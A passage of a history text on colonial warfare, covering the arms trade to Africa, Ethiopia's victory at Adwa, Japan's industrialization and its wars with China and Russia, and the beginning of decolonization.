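Comparisons across 1917 have a serious problem, because a colonial army of the 1880s differed from a later one in much more than its vehicles. It could often find local allies, and foreign governments rarely supplied its opponents. Lyall and Wilson control for some of these differences. They estimate that after 1917, rebels who had both foreign aid and a refuge across a border reduced the government's chance of winning by 87 percent. Foreign occupiers also did worse than other governments after 1917, but not before. Mechanization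 still has an effect within the later period, so their argument still holds there, but this effect cannot show that foraging made nineteenth-century armies successful.

Missing and doubtful cases also make the early win rate uncertain. Lyall and Wilson include only 105 wars from before 1900 and accept that this is an undercount, especially of wars in which a colonial army destroyed a whole society. Including those wars would probably raise the early win rate further. But they also count South Africa as a win, even though the peace of 1902 promised eventual self-government. Because that was a political concession, the war fits their definition of a win only if the British had defeated the Boers militarily and destroyed their organization.

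MacDonald's own figures make it hard to attribute the early victories to brutality alone. Colonial powers targeted civilians in 69 percent of his nineteenth-century cases and 87 percent of his twentieth-century ones, but they won less often in the later period. Part of the increase may come from better records of the later wars.

### What a lead in firepower bought

Firepower let colonial armies take capitals and ports and hold them with small garrisons. The Dutch held Aceh's capital from 1874, but for more than twenty years they could do little to tax or govern most of the country beyond their forts. Of the five links, they had victory in battle but not control of territory.

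Colonial armies gained control after years of marching, fort-building and hunger. A lead in production also helped, since Britain could afford to ship a quarter of a million men to South Africa and feed them there. Isolation weakened the guerrillas. The French defeated the sultan of Morocco's army, and the sultan later turned against Abd el-Kader, who surrendered in 1847. American warships kept most foreign weapons from reaching the Philippines.

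Colonial wars also needed the support of voters at home. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that strong countries lose small wars because their survival is not at stake and their people tire of fighting. Filipino guerrillas hoped that American voters would tire of the war and elect William Jennings Bryan, who opposed annexing the islands, as president in 1900. He lost, and many guerrillas gave up over the following months. British voters also re-elected their government that autumn, when the war in South Africa seemed nearly over.

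The Boers surrendered in May 1902, and Britain gave them £3 million to help rebuild their farms. Louis Botha, who had commanded the Transvaal's army against the British, became prime minister of the Transvaal in 1907 and of the Union of South Africa in 1910.

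## The arms trade and Ethiopia's victory at Adwa, 1870–1896

The Boers bought their best rifles in Germany, and Samori Touré got most of his from European traders. Both had an unusual number of modern guns, but Europeans sold firearms to Africans throughout the conquest, often to people their own governments were about to attack. Most of the buyers lost anyway. The great exception was Ethiopia, which armed itself with European rifles and destroyed an Italian army in 1896.

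### The trade in surplus rifles

The French army adopted new rifles in 1866, 1874 and 1886. Other armies changed theirs almost as often, and each change left a government with hundreds of thousands of working rifles to store, scrap or sell. Dealers bought many of them cheaply and shipped them abroad. Arms makers also needed foreign customers, because orders from their own armies no longer kept them in business. Grant argues in *Rulers, guns, and money* that these firms followed their own commercial interests while persuading their governments that arms sales brought national prestige.

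Estimates of how many guns reached Africa are rough. In the mid-1860s Birmingham alone sent perhaps 100,000 to 150,000 a year to West Africa, nearly all cheap muskets. At that rate, Birmingham would have needed 130 to 200 years to send the twenty million guns often attributed to it, so that total is either too high or also covers much of the slave-trade era.

The records for Zanzibar, the main port of entry for East Africa, are better. *Firearms in the East African Hinterland* (Pawełczak, 2025) gives imports of about 23,000 guns in 1859–60, 3,000 in 1872–73 and 141,000 in 1877–78. The last figure is estimated from the value of the shipments, assuming an average price of two Maria Theresa thalers, the silver coins that traders used there. At three thalers a gun, the total would be 94,000. Either way, imports rose steeply as prices fell. A British army musket cost about four thalers on the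 coast in the 1840s, but by the 1880s a Winchester repeating rifle, probably second-hand, cost as little as two.

Selling rifles inland was very profitable. Arab merchants sold two Winchesters, worth five thalers each on the coast, to the ruler Mirambo in what is now western Tanzania. He paid with about 80 kilograms of ivory worth at least 400 thalers on the coast, at least forty times the price of the rifles there, not counting transport costs.

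Many of the guns were poorly made. Pawełczak cites a report that some fell apart after four or five shots, and in the 1890s a Spanish factory made cheap imitations of the Winchester. Getting powder was a bigger problem. Zanzibar's rulers tried to stop sales of gunpowder to non-Muslims, and the chiefs of Usambara, in the mountains behind the coast, had to send trusted men to the ports with livestock and ivory to trade for it. What they brought back depended partly on the goodwill of local notables. Powder became the most valuable loot in the region's wars.

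### The Brussels Act of 1890

By the late 1880s colonial governments had begun to worry that rifles made in their own countries would be used against them. In 1888–89 Germany, Britain, Italy and Portugal blockaded the East African coast to keep arms from rebels and slave traders. *Banning the sale of modern firearms in Africa* (Brahm 2021) traces the international ban to that blockade. The powers agreed on the ban at an anti-slavery conference in Brussels and signed the General Act on 2 July 1890.

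Many supporters of arms controls sincerely wanted to end slave raiding, which depended on guns, but officials also feared armed resistance to colonial rule. Cooper, in *Submission to Committees on Arms Export Controls*, quotes a British colonial official who feared having to pacify a huge population "armed with first-class breech-loading rifles."

The ban covered the width of Africa between 20 degrees north and 22 degrees south, along with islands up to 100 nautical miles offshore. It applied above all to "rifles and improved weapons" and their ammunition, according to the official British text printed in The London Gazette. Colonial authorities had to keep imported guns in public warehouses. They could release only smoothbore flintlocks and ordinary powder for general sale, and not even those for regions with a slave trade. They could still arm their own troops with any weapons and license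 individuals to carry modern guns for self-defense. If everyone had obeyed the Act, Africans would have had flintlocks like those used at Waterloo against troops with magazine rifles.

Enforcement varied from place to place. Cooper (2018), in *Race, Sovereignty and Free Trade*, finds that governments carried out the Act more widely than historians have recognized. British officials in Sierra Leone cut off Samori's main supply of breech-loaders in the early 1890s. But the zone ended just north of the Transvaal, so the Boers could legally import as many rifles as they could afford.

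The largest gap in the controls on the arms trade was the French port of Djibouti, on the Gulf of Aden. A British report of the early 1900s, in Qatar Digital Library's *Arms Traffic*, found no real French effort to stop smuggling there. The French official in charge said he had no force to carry out strict rules. Large consignments of arms arrived for the emperor of Ethiopia, and nobody could tell where they ended up.

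The Act gave France a possible excuse. A country that held the coast could not normally refuse passage to arms bound for another signatory's inland territory if the government there certified their use. It therefore mattered a great deal whether Ethiopia was an independent state or an Italian protectorate.

### How Menelik armed Ethiopia

Ethiopian rulers had learned the value of breech-loaders in the 1870s. Emperor Yohannes IV defeated Egyptian invasions in 1875 and 1876, capturing thousands of modern rifles. According to Richard Caulk's *Firearms and princely power in Ethiopia in the nineteenth century*, by the last quarter of the century nobody could seriously compete for the throne without such weapons.

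Menelik, the king of Shewa in central Ethiopia, was Yohannes's vassal and rival. Italy, which had occupied the Red Sea port of Massawa in 1885, supplied him with rifles, hoping to weaken Yohannes. When Yohannes died fighting the Mahdists in March 1889, Menelik claimed the throne. On 2 May he signed a treaty with Italy at Wuchale. The textbook *Ways of the World with Sources* notes that he was willing to give up some northern land to get the treaty. Italy then lent him four million lire. By the usual account, his cousin Ras Makonnen brought back 38,000 rifles and 28 cannon from a visit to Rome.

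Article 17 of the treaty's Amharic version allowed Menelik to use the Italian government to deal with other powers. The Italian version required him to do so, and Italy announced to the rest of Europe that Ethiopia was its protectorate. *The Battle of Adwa* (Milkias and Metaferia, 2005) includes an account of how the Italian negotiator, Count Pietro Antonelli, misled Menelik into thinking that the texts were the same.

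Menelik used Italy's services at least once, when he asked the Italian prime minister, Francesco Crispi, to have an ambassador speak for him at the Brussels conference and to keep Ethiopia from losing access to "the necessary arms and ammunition." The request is consistent with either version of the treaty. In early 1893, Italy gave Menelik two million cartridges to try to keep his friendship, and he accepted them but renounced the treaty within weeks.

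By then he had other suppliers. Forgotten Weapons' *The Gras in Ethiopia* reports that France sent Gras rifles, the model it had adopted in 1874, to block Italian expansion. Russia sent Berdan rifles to help a fellow Orthodox country, though it is unclear how many arrived before the war. Makonnen governed Harar, the trading city on the road to the coast, and managed much of the arms traffic. The military history blog Weapons and Warfare estimates that Menelik's army may have had as many as 100,000 breech-loaders by 1896. The Italian gift of cartridges would have provided only twenty rounds for each, so Menelik needed a steady supply of ammunition as well as guns.

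Menelik paid for all this with loans and a growing trade in ivory, gold, coffee and other goods, much of it from southern lands that his armies were conquering with the new rifles. Slaves were another source of income. *Baron Fava to Mr. Gresham*, a letter from Italy's ambassador in Washington, forwarded a note in which the Italian foreign minister accused Menelik of collecting a tax of one dollar on every slave his soldiers brought into Shewa. The minister wanted the other powers to enforce the Brussels Act against Ethiopia, so he had a reason to exaggerate, but Menelik's southern campaigns did take large numbers of captives.

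### From Coatit to Adwa

The first clash went badly for the Ethiopians. In January 1895 Ras Mengesha, the ruler of the northern province of Tigray, attacked the Italians at Coatit with about 19,000 men, about 12,000 of them with rifles. General Oreste Baratieri had fewer than 3,900 men, nearly all of them Eritrean soldiers, or askari. Perhaps 1,500 of Mengesha's men died, compared with 95 on the Italian side, and he used up most of his ammunition.

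Baratieri then occupied much of Tigray. In September Menelik called the whole country to war. Each regional lord brought his own followers, and thousands of women and servants came to carry food, cook and tend the wounded. A tithe on crops, which Menelik had introduced in 1892, helped feed the army. The army grew as it marched several hundred miles north, and estimates of its eventual size range from 73,000 to more than 100,000. In December its vanguard of about 30,000 overwhelmed an Italian force of 2,350 at Amba Alagi.

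By late February 1896 the two main armies faced each other near Adwa, and both were running out of food. Menelik was close to sending his men home. Baratieri considered retreating, but Crispi had sent him a scornful telegram demanding a victory, and his four brigade commanders urged him to attack. On the night of 29 February he sent their brigades forward to occupy a line of hills before dawn. He seems to have hoped that Menelik would either attack this strong position or withdraw.

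The brigades marched by moonlight along mountain tracks, with a poor sketch map that misplaced one of the hills. General Matteo Albertone's brigade reached the place marked on the map, but his guides told him that the hill with that name was several miles farther on, so he kept going towards the Ethiopian camps.

| Brigade | Riflemen | Guns | What happened on 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albertone (left) | 4,076 | 14 | Fought alone from about 6 a.m. and broke by mid-morning |
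| Arimondi (center) | 2,493 | 12 | Collapsed around noon |
| Ellena (reserve) | 4,150 | 12 | Went into the center piecemeal and retreated with it |
| Dabormida (right) | 3,800 | 18 | Entered a separate valley and fought there until late afternoon |
| Total | 14,519 | 56 | |

Albertone's mountain guns killed many of the first attackers, but the Ethiopians outflanked him on both sides. They had about forty guns of their own, including quick-firing Hotchkiss cannon on the heights. When the survivors of Albertone's brigade fled towards the center, the Ethiopians followed so closely that Arimondi's men could not fire without hitting their own side. Baratieri had ordered Dabormida to support Albertone, but Dabormida took a valley that led away from both Albertone and the center, and he never received an order to retreat.

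A model by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester gives a rough idea of what this separation cost. If every soldier can fire at any enemy, an army's fighting strength rises with the square of its numbers, since a larger army fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more men. Four brigades that fight one after another have a combined strength of:

4,076² + 2,493² + 4,150² + 3,800² ≈ 54 million

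The same men fighting together have a strength of:

14,519² ≈ 211 million

By this measure the Italians wasted about three-quarters of their strength. They actually wasted less, because some of the fighting overlapped and the hills kept many men on both sides from firing at all.

About 6,000 of Baratieri's men died, including Arimondi and Dabormida, and the Ethiopians took up to 3,900 prisoners, including Albertone. They captured all 56 guns and about 11,000 rifles. They treated most of the Italian prisoners fairly well, but cut off the right hand and left foot of several hundred askari, whom they regarded as traitors. Between 3,900 and 7,000 Ethiopians died. The loss ratio was therefore close to one to one, compared with about 16 to one in Italy's favor at Coatit and 200 to one in Britain's favor at Omdurman.

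### What decided the battle

Numbers alone cannot explain Ethiopia's victory at Adwa. Ethiopians outnumbered the Italian side there by between four and seven to one, depending on the count, but they had lost at Coatit with an advantage of about five to one. At Adwa, unlike at Coatit, they had artillery and enough cartridges for a full day's fighting, a much larger share of them had modern rifles, and the Italians had split their army into four.

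Baratieri's mistakes probably turned a defeat or a stalemate into a disaster. If he had stayed in his trenches a few days longer, hunger might have broken up Menelik's army. But the Ethiopians could exploit his error because they had rifles. The Italians carried magazine rifles based on a design from 1870, which were somewhat better than most Ethiopian weapons but did not outrange them by much. The broken ground at Adwa also gave the attacking Ethiopians cover that the Khalifa's men lacked on the plain at Omdurman.

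Ethiopian unity may have mattered more than any single weapon. Crispi had counted on the northern lords to desert Menelik, but Mengesha, the son of Menelik's former rival Yohannes, fought for Menelik. In February two Tigrayan leaders serving with the Italians changed sides and attacked the Italian supply line, and Baratieri had to send troops to guard it. Italy had no important ally left in the country, unlike the British in India.

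The Zulu had also destroyed a European-led force at Isandlwana, but Britain sent another army and won within months. Italy was poorer than Britain. Riots over the defeat at Adwa broke out in Italian cities, and Crispi's government fell within days. A second invasion would also have met an Ethiopian army with more rifles than it had at Adwa. In October 1896 Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence. Menelik did not try to drive the Italians out of Eritrea, which they kept until 1941.

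### Why other rulers with modern rifles lost

King Behanzin of Dahomey, in what is now Benin, bought several thousand modern rifles, mainly from German merchants on his coast. In 1892 the French blockaded that coast and marched inland with a few thousand men. Dahomey's soldiers fought bravely, but many fired from the hip and aimed too high. The French took the capital in November. They had also taken the ports, which had supplied Behanzin's ammunition and much of his revenue.

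Samori had better-trained men than Menelik and made some of his own ammunition, but French advances steadily pushed him away from the traders of Sierra Leone. Menelik kept his route to the sea because no single power controlled all the coast near Ethiopia, and France gained more from arming him than from helping Italy disarm him.

The effect of drill is harder to assess. Ethiopia never built a standing army on European lines, and Caulk points out that rifles spread widely enough among its regional lords to help keep power divided. Its soldiers learned to use firearms in twenty years of wars with Egyptians, Mahdists, Italians and each other. Ethiopia also had an advantage over Dahomey and Samori's state because Menelik could tax and recruit across a large, fertile and fairly populous country. Even so, he could barely feed 100,000 men for five months.

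### The Italian invasion of 1935–36

After Adwa, European governments kept trying to limit what Ethiopia could buy. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy agreed to supervise arms shipments to the country, according to a French document collection forwarded in *Ambassador McCormick to the Secretary of State*. After the First World War they drew up a wider convention. It never came into force, but Cooper notes that the European powers informally agreed to apply it in Africa and the Middle East. An American official thought it was meant "to diminish the power of resistance of the natives."

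Italy invaded Ethiopia again on 3 October 1935, with several hundred thousand men, hundreds of aircraft, and tanks. Emperor Haile Selassie could raise a large army, but many of his soldiers carried the same types of rifle used at Adwa, and he had only about a dozen aircraft, few of them fit to fly. Earlier that year Britain and France had stopped arms exports to both countries. The embargo hurt only Ethiopia, because Italy made its own arms. The League of Nations lifted the embargo on Ethiopia in October, too late for it to buy much modern equipment and learn to use it.

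From December the Italians also used mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, although both countries had accepted a treaty banning such weapons. They first dropped it in bombs and later sprayed it from aircraft. Haile Selassie told the League that groups of up to eighteen planes flew one behind another so that the spray formed a continuous sheet over soldiers, villages, cattle and rivers. Most of his troops had no masks or protective clothing.

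Bought weapons had worked in 1896 because battles then depended largely on infantry, and a rifle twenty years out of date was almost as good as a new one. Any soldier could learn to use it, and it needed little except cartridges. By 1935 defence against bombers required fighters, pilots, mechanics, fuel and a continuous supply of parts, and Ethiopia could neither produce these nor import enough of them. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936. Guerrillas fought on in the countryside, and Haile Selassie returned to the city with British help on 5 May 1941.

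## Japan's industrialization and its defeat of Russia, 1853–1905

Ethiopia kept its independence with imported rifles but never learned to make modern weapons. Japan also bought arms abroad, but it built modern industry at the same time, mainly so that no industrial power could conquer or control it. Historians call this defensive industrialization.

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy brought four warships, two of them steamers, into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open itself to foreigners. Japanese officials knew how Britain had beaten China in the Opium War, and they gave way. Treaties signed over the next five years opened Japanese ports, took away the government's right to set its own tariffs, and exempted foreigners from Japanese courts. In 1905 Japan defeated Russia, one of the largest military powers in Europe.

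Between 1853 and 1905, Japan narrowed its military gap with Europe much more than its production gap. By Maddison's estimates, Japanese income per person in 1905 was about a quarter of Britain's, barely a higher share than in 1870, though it was close to Russia's.

### From domains to a national government

Before 1868 Japan had no national army or treasury. The shogun, a hereditary military ruler, governed about 15 percent of the country directly. Some 260 lords ruled the rest, each with his own soldiers, taxes and laws, according to *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018). After Perry's visit, coastal lords began to cast cannon and buy guns, which strained their finances. Two of the strongest domains, Satsuma and Choshu, fought Western warships in 1863–64 and fared badly. In 1868 they and their allies overthrew the shogun and formed a government under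 the young Emperor Meiji.

The new leaders had campaigned against foreigners but copied them once in power. In 1871 they replaced the domains with prefectures, which ended the lords' separate armies. In 1873 they introduced conscription, so that commoners would serve alongside or instead of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class. They also turned the samurai's rice stipends into government bonds.

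A land tax paid for much of this. The old rice tax had varied with the harvest, but from 1873 landowners owed 3 percent of their land's assessed value, so the treasury knew roughly what it would receive. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) estimates that by 1884 Japan collected about eight times as much tax per person as China.

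Many Japanese hated the reforms. Farmers rioted against the land tax, conscription and compulsory schools, and some risings involved up to 100,000 people. In three prefectures, rumors spread that the government was drawing people's blood and sending it down the telegraph wires to foreigners. The government executed ringleaders but also cut the land tax to 2.5 percent in 1877. That year a largely conscript army put down a samurai rebellion in Satsuma.

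### Arsenals, foreign teachers and students abroad

French engineers began building a naval dockyard at Yokosuka, south of Edo, in 1865. The Meiji government later took it over, along with the gun works of the shogun and the lords, and set up army arsenals in Tokyo and Osaka. In the 1880s the government sold many of its civilian factories and mines to private owners but kept the arsenals and naval yards.

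Machines were of little use without people who understood them. One of the shogun's purchasing agents had advised bringing home a foreign instructor, "a live machine", with each dead one. The government hired about 2,400 foreigners, who worked a total of 9,506 person-years, or about four years each. They spent more than half of that time working for schools or for the ministries that built railways, telegraphs and other public works. In 1876 foreign staff cost about 2 percent of the government's budget.

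Henry Dyer, a young Scottish engineer, ran the new Imperial College of Engineering, where students worked from British manuals and spent long periods in mines and workshops. In 1871 the government sent about a hundred officials and students abroad on the Iwakura Mission, a two-year tour of Western countries. British engineers directed construction of Japan's first railway, which opened in 1872, but by 1880 Japanese engineers had built a line through the hills east of Kyoto on their own.

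### Translating the industrial revolution

Foreign teachers could reach only a few thousand students. Juhász and colleagues argue that Japanese industry began to grow rapidly when ordinary businessmen and mechanics could read about Western techniques in Japanese.

A search of library catalogs for technical books in 33 languages found that 84 percent of those published by 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. Japanese readers were hardly better off than Arabic readers, partly because their language had no words for most of the machines. When the lord of Satsuma obtained an English book on cotton spinning in the 1850s, his adviser could not read it until it had been translated into Dutch, which took a year.

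Government translators made new words from Chinese characters that educated Japanese already knew. The word for telegraph, *denshin*, combines the characters for "electric" and "message". Official dictionaries then gave all translators the same vocabulary. Before the 1860s, about 100 new words entered Japanese each year. The rate rose to about 500 after the first English–Japanese dictionary and to more than 1,000 after a larger one in 1871. About three-quarters of the translators of technical books in 1870–85 worked for the government. Japan's national library holds 706 technical books in Japanese from before 1880 and 2,823 from before 1890.

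Manufactures stayed at about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883, then rose to around 60 percent by 1896. To find out whether the books had contributed, Juhász and colleagues measured how much each industry could have learned from British inventions. They compared English manuals for the industry with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. They turned each set of texts into a list of numbers, one for each word or two-word phrase, with more weight on the rarer terms. An industry's score is then:

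score = (B · T) ÷ (|B| × |T|)

Here B is the list for the patents and T is the list for the industry's manuals. B · T multiplies the two numbers for each term and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the lists, |B| and |T|, keeps a text's length from raising the score. The score is 0 if the texts share no terms and 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions. Textile yarn had the highest score, 0.146, while lead and spices scored 0.01 or less.

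They then compared these scores with export growth in 93 industries across 37 countries and colonies between 1880 and 1910. In Japan, if an industry scored one standard deviation higher than another (a moderately large difference), its annual export growth was 12 percentage points higher and its annual productivity growth 1.2 points higher. Outside Japan, high-scoring industries did slightly worse than others on average.

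The timing also fits. Between 1875 and 1880, before most of the books existed, Japan's high-scoring industries grew more slowly than the rest. By 1890 they were growing faster, and by 1895 the difference was statistically clear.

The evidence from Western countries is weaker. In countries where people did not speak one of the four main technical languages, the estimated effect was minus 7.0 points. It was 7.8 points higher where they did, for a total of less than one point, compared with 12 in Japan. The paper attributes this difference to Japan's late start, which left it more to learn from old British patents. That is reasonable, but it leaves Japan as the only strong case. The scores also account for only about 11 percent of the variation in growth among Japanese industries.

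The price of silver was also falling in the 1880s, and because the yen was a silver currency, Japanese goods became cheaper in Europe and America. But that would have helped exporters in general, and the result holds even without textiles, the industry that most obviously benefited. The paper puts enrollment in 1890 at 91 percent of boys and 72 percent of girls, but the usual official series reaches those levels only in 1900, so schooling may have spread more slowly than the paper reports.

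Translation was probably an important part of Japan's success, but it was not enough by itself. China published tens of thousands of technical books in the 1950s, yet its income per person was barely higher in 1961 than in 1950.

### Machines without skills in the colonies

Colonies received a great deal of Western machinery without learning to build it. *The Tentacles of Progress* (Headrick, 1990) argues that the equipment Europeans sent to their colonies between 1850 and 1940 left those economies underdeveloped instead of starting an industrial revolution. By the late nineteenth century a blacksmith's or weaver's skills were little help in building an engine or running a steelworks, and a new factory cost far more than it had in 1800. Colonial officials also tried to limit the spread of technology, according to a synopsis of the book from the bookseller Blackwell's.

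In 1900 India had about six times as many miles of railway track as Japan. But Indian workshops built only about 700 locomotives before independence, while British firms sold India more than 12,000. Japan built its first locomotive in 1893 and had nearly stopped importing them by the First World War.

High tariffs cannot explain the difference, because treaties kept Japan from setting its own tariffs until 1911. But the Japanese government controlled whom it trained and hired, and it replaced expensive foreign engineers with Japanese ones as soon as it could. The British officials who ran India's railways were used to ordering equipment from Britain and gave senior engineering posts mostly to British men.

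### China's arsenals and fleets

China was also independent, and in some ways it began modernizing before Japan. In the "self-strengthening" movement that began in 1861, officials founded arsenals, shipyards, naval academies and translation schools. The Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai made rifles and steamships, and French engineers helped set up a large shipyard at Fuzhou. But the movement brought no new land tax, conscription or compulsory schooling. China's first working railway, a nine-mile line near Shanghai, opened in 1876, and officials tore it up the next year after local protests. Juhász and colleagues count about 1,000 technical books in Chinese in 1950, compared with about 70,000 in Japanese.

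Koyama and colleagues think China's size gave its leaders reasons to hesitate over change, whereas historians have often said they were simply less willing to change. In their model, a country is a line, and enemies may threaten one end or both. A government's power fades with distance from its base. Power of strength M costs the government 10 + 0.1M², so each extra unit of strength costs more than the one before. They make Japan 2 units long and China 18, and each unit of length yields 10 in taxes.

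Suppose a threat of strength 3 appears at both ends of Japan. Two separate rulers would each collect 10 and spend it all on the fixed cost, with nothing left for defense. A single ruler would collect 20 and need power of 6.2, at a cost of:

10 + 0.1 × 6.2² ≈ 14

Uniting the country therefore makes defense affordable. China already faces a threat of 20 from the north, and now it also faces a threat of 3 from the sea. One ruler based in the middle would need power of almost 79 to guard both ends, which would cost about 630, but he collects only 180. Two rulers, each based near his own frontier, could guard both ends for about 54 in total.

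The Qing court did let provincial governors raise their own armies, taxes and fleets, though it never fully trusted them. Reform is also harder in the model's China because a government must be able to enforce it everywhere, and neither ruler's power reaches far into the interior. Sng and Moriguchi (2014), in *Asia's little divergence*, add that an emperor who could not watch distant officials closely had to keep taxes low to give them less chance to exploit people.

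The model explains why Chinese leaders disagreed about reform, but its numbers were chosen to make the contrast clear. It also treats the loss of power over distance as fixed, although railways and telegraphs would have reduced it. Russia was larger than China, and its government built a railway across Siberia. A review of Peer Vries's book *Averting a Great Divergence* points out that individual Chinese officials certainly wanted to modernize, and gives the example of Li Hongzhang, who built up the northern (Beiyang) fleet.

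### The war of 1894–95

China and Japan went to war in 1894 over control of Korea. China's Beiyang fleet included two German-built battleships larger than anything in the Japanese navy. Japan's best ships were also foreign-built, but they were newer and faster and had more quick-firing guns. The fleets fought at the mouth of the Yalu River on 17 September, where China lost five ships and Japan lost none. In November, Japanese troops took Port Arthur, a fortress in southern Manchuria, in a day and then massacred many of its inhabitants.

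China's other fleets gave the Beiyang fleet almost no help. When what remained of it surrendered in February 1895, a Chinese officer asked the Japanese to return one cruiser because it belonged to the Guangdong squadron, which was not taking part in the war. Both navies had bought most of their main ships in Europe, so the outcome depended more on organization, training and money than on the ability to build warships.

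Japan gained Taiwan and an indemnity of 200 million taels of silver, about 300 million yen. The war had cost Japan just over 200 million yen, according to the historian Stewart Lone. Russia, Germany and France forced Japan to give back Port Arthur and the peninsula around it, and three years later Russia leased them from China. The Japanese government spent much of the indemnity on a new fleet.

### The war with Russia

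Japan attacked the Russian squadron at Port Arthur on the night of 8 February 1904, before declaring war. Russia had about three times Japan's population and a much larger army, but most of its troops were more than 4,000 miles away. They had to travel on the Trans-Siberian railway, which had a single track and a gap at Lake Baikal. Until the line around the lake was ready that autumn, troops crossed by ferry or over the ice. At first the railway could carry only a few military trains a day. Japan could land an army in Korea or Manchuria within days, as long as its navy controlled the sea.

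| | Japanese forces | Russian forces | Japanese losses | Russian losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port Arthur, August 1904–January 1905 | about 100,000 | about 50,000 | about 58,000 killed or wounded | about 31,000 killed or wounded; the rest surrendered |
| Mukden, February–March 1905 | 250,000 | 292,000 | 16,553 killed, 53,476 wounded | 8,705 killed, 51,388 wounded, 29,330 missing |
| Tsushima, May 1905 | 4 battleships, 29 cruisers | 11 battleships, 9 cruisers | 117 dead, 3 torpedo boats | 5,045 dead, 21 ships sunk |

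At Port Arthur, which had fallen in a day in 1894, Japanese infantry charged trenches, barbed wire and machine guns for months. The army brought in eleven-inch howitzers that the Osaka arsenal had made for coastal forts. In December it captured a hill overlooking the harbor, and observers there directed the howitzers' fire, which sank most of the Russian squadron.

More than half a million men fought for almost three weeks at Mukden, the capital of Manchuria. The Russians retreated, but the Japanese were too exhausted to destroy their army. The two sides had similar weapons on land, and neither could win without heavy losses. More Japanese than Russians died over the whole war.

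Russia had meanwhile sent its Baltic fleet on a voyage of seven months and 18,000 nautical miles. Admiral Togo Heihachiro met it in the Tsushima Strait, between Japan and Korea, on 27 May. Three of the eleven Russian battleships were small coastal ones, and weed and barnacles had slowed the whole fleet. Togo's ships were faster, and their crews shot better and had practiced together. Russia lost about 43 men for every one Japan lost. As at Adwa, the losing side's forces were divided, since Togo faced Russia's Pacific and Baltic fleets one after the other.

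### What Japan made and what it bought

Japan began the war with six battleships, all built in Britain. Its eight armored cruisers came from Britain, Italy, France and Germany. Japan could not have built such a fleet itself, because its steelworks at Yawata had opened only in 1901 and had trouble producing usable steel. The four newest Russian battleships at Tsushima had been built in Russia, at St. Petersburg, but the Japanese sank three and captured the fourth.

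Japan also depended on foreign money. According to Ogawa's *Expenditures of the Russo-Japanese war*, the war cost 1,730 million yen in total, loans covered about four-fifths of that, and more than half of the borrowing was foreign. The central banker Takahashi Korekiyo paid for almost half the war by selling £82 million of bonds, mainly in London and New York, according to Smethurst's *Takahashi Korekiyo, the Rothschilds and the Russo-Japanese War, 1904–1907*.

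The first loans were expensive. In May 1904 Japan received £90 for each £100 bond, paid 6 percent interest on the full £100, and had to repay that amount after seven years, so the loan cost about 7.9 percent a year. In the second loan it received only £86.50, which raised the cost to about 8.7 percent. Japan also had to pledge its customs revenue as security. Jacob Schiff, a New York banker, took half of the first loan because he hoped a Russian defeat would help Russia's persecuted Jews. Japan got better terms in 1905, after it had begun to win.

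Japan also benefited from its 1902 alliance with Britain, which promised to fight if a second power joined a war against Japan. This discouraged Russia's ally France from joining. But the British government refused to guarantee Japan's loans.

Japanese industry contributed more to the army than to the navy. Japanese arsenals made the army's standard rifle and many of its guns and shells, though the army also had to order shells from Europe. Japanese dockyards repaired the fleet before Tsushima, and Japanese chemists and engineers supplied its high explosive and radio sets. Exports of silk and cotton yarn helped pay for what Japan bought abroad.

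Japan probably could not have won without British-built ships and foreign loans, but China had also bought battleships before its 1894 war with Japan, and it lost. Twenty years of training engineers, sailors and officers let Japan use its purchases well, and its tax system made lenders willing to trust it. Russia's distance from the war and the revolution that began there in January 1905 also helped Japan a great deal. If Russia had kept fighting, it could have brought more troops to Manchuria, while Japan was running out of trained officers and money.

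The peace treaty of September 1905 reflected that weakness. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *War and the Finance Domain* (2021) attributes Japan's concessions to the risk that it would default on its debts. Japan received Port Arthur, the railway in southern Manchuria and half of Sakhalin, but no indemnity, and crowds in Tokyo rioted at the news.

### Japan's own empire

Long before it beat Russia, Japan had begun to treat its neighbors as the Western powers had treated it. In 1876, twenty-three years after Perry's visit, it sent warships to make Korea sign an unequal treaty. After the war of 1904–05 it made Korea a protectorate. In 1907 it disbanded the Korean army, and many of the soldiers joined guerrilla bands. Japanese troops burned villages that supported the guerrillas and, by their own count, killed more than 17,000 Koreans in about five years and lost fewer than 200 men. Japan annexed Korea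 in 1910.

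## Why colonial rule ended, 1914–1975

Japan held Korea for 35 years and lost it, with the rest of its empire, in 1945. By 1975 the European empires in Asia and Africa were gone too. Jansen and Osterhammel's *Decolonization* (2017) counts about 644 million people living in colonies and other dependencies in 1938, and about 2 million today. Yet the colonial powers still had far more industry than the people they ruled, and usually better weapons. Industry had made colonies cheap to control in the late nineteenth century, but by the middle of the twentieth, controlling them cost more than most governments would pay.

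### How long colonial rule lasted

Colonial rule lasted less than a century in most of Africa and in Indochina, but longer in India.

| Territory | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal | 1765 | 1947 | 182 |
| Punjab | 1849 | 1947 | 98 |
| Algiers | 1830 | 1962 | 132 |
| Southern Vietnam | 1862 | 1954 | 92 |
| Northern Vietnam | 1884 | 1954 | 70 |
| Dahomey | 1892 | 1960 | 68 |
| Asante | 1896 | 1957 | 61 |
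| Sudan | 1898 | 1956 | 58 |

In much of Africa, colonial rule lasted no longer than one long life. A child of ten who saw British troops occupy Kumasi in 1896 would have been 71 when Ghana became independent in 1957. In India, by contrast, Britain had been the dominant power in most of the country for about 130 years by independence in 1947, and it had ruled even the Punjab, one of its last large conquests there, for 98 years.

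The African exceptions are mostly on the coasts and include Algeria and Luanda, in Angola. The Portuguese held Luanda for almost four hundred years but controlled little of Angola's interior until the end of the nineteenth century.

### Two world wars

The First World War damaged Europe's prestige in the colonies but did not shrink its empires. Britain and France took over most of Germany's colonies and the Arab lands of the Ottoman Empire as League of Nations "mandates". Klose (2014), in *Decolonization and Revolution*, places the greatest extent of colonial rule between the two world wars. More than a million Indians and Africans had served in the First World War, and nationalists asked for self-government in return. They already had Japan's 1905 victory over Russia as an example, but before 1939 they won few of their demands outside Egypt and Iraq.

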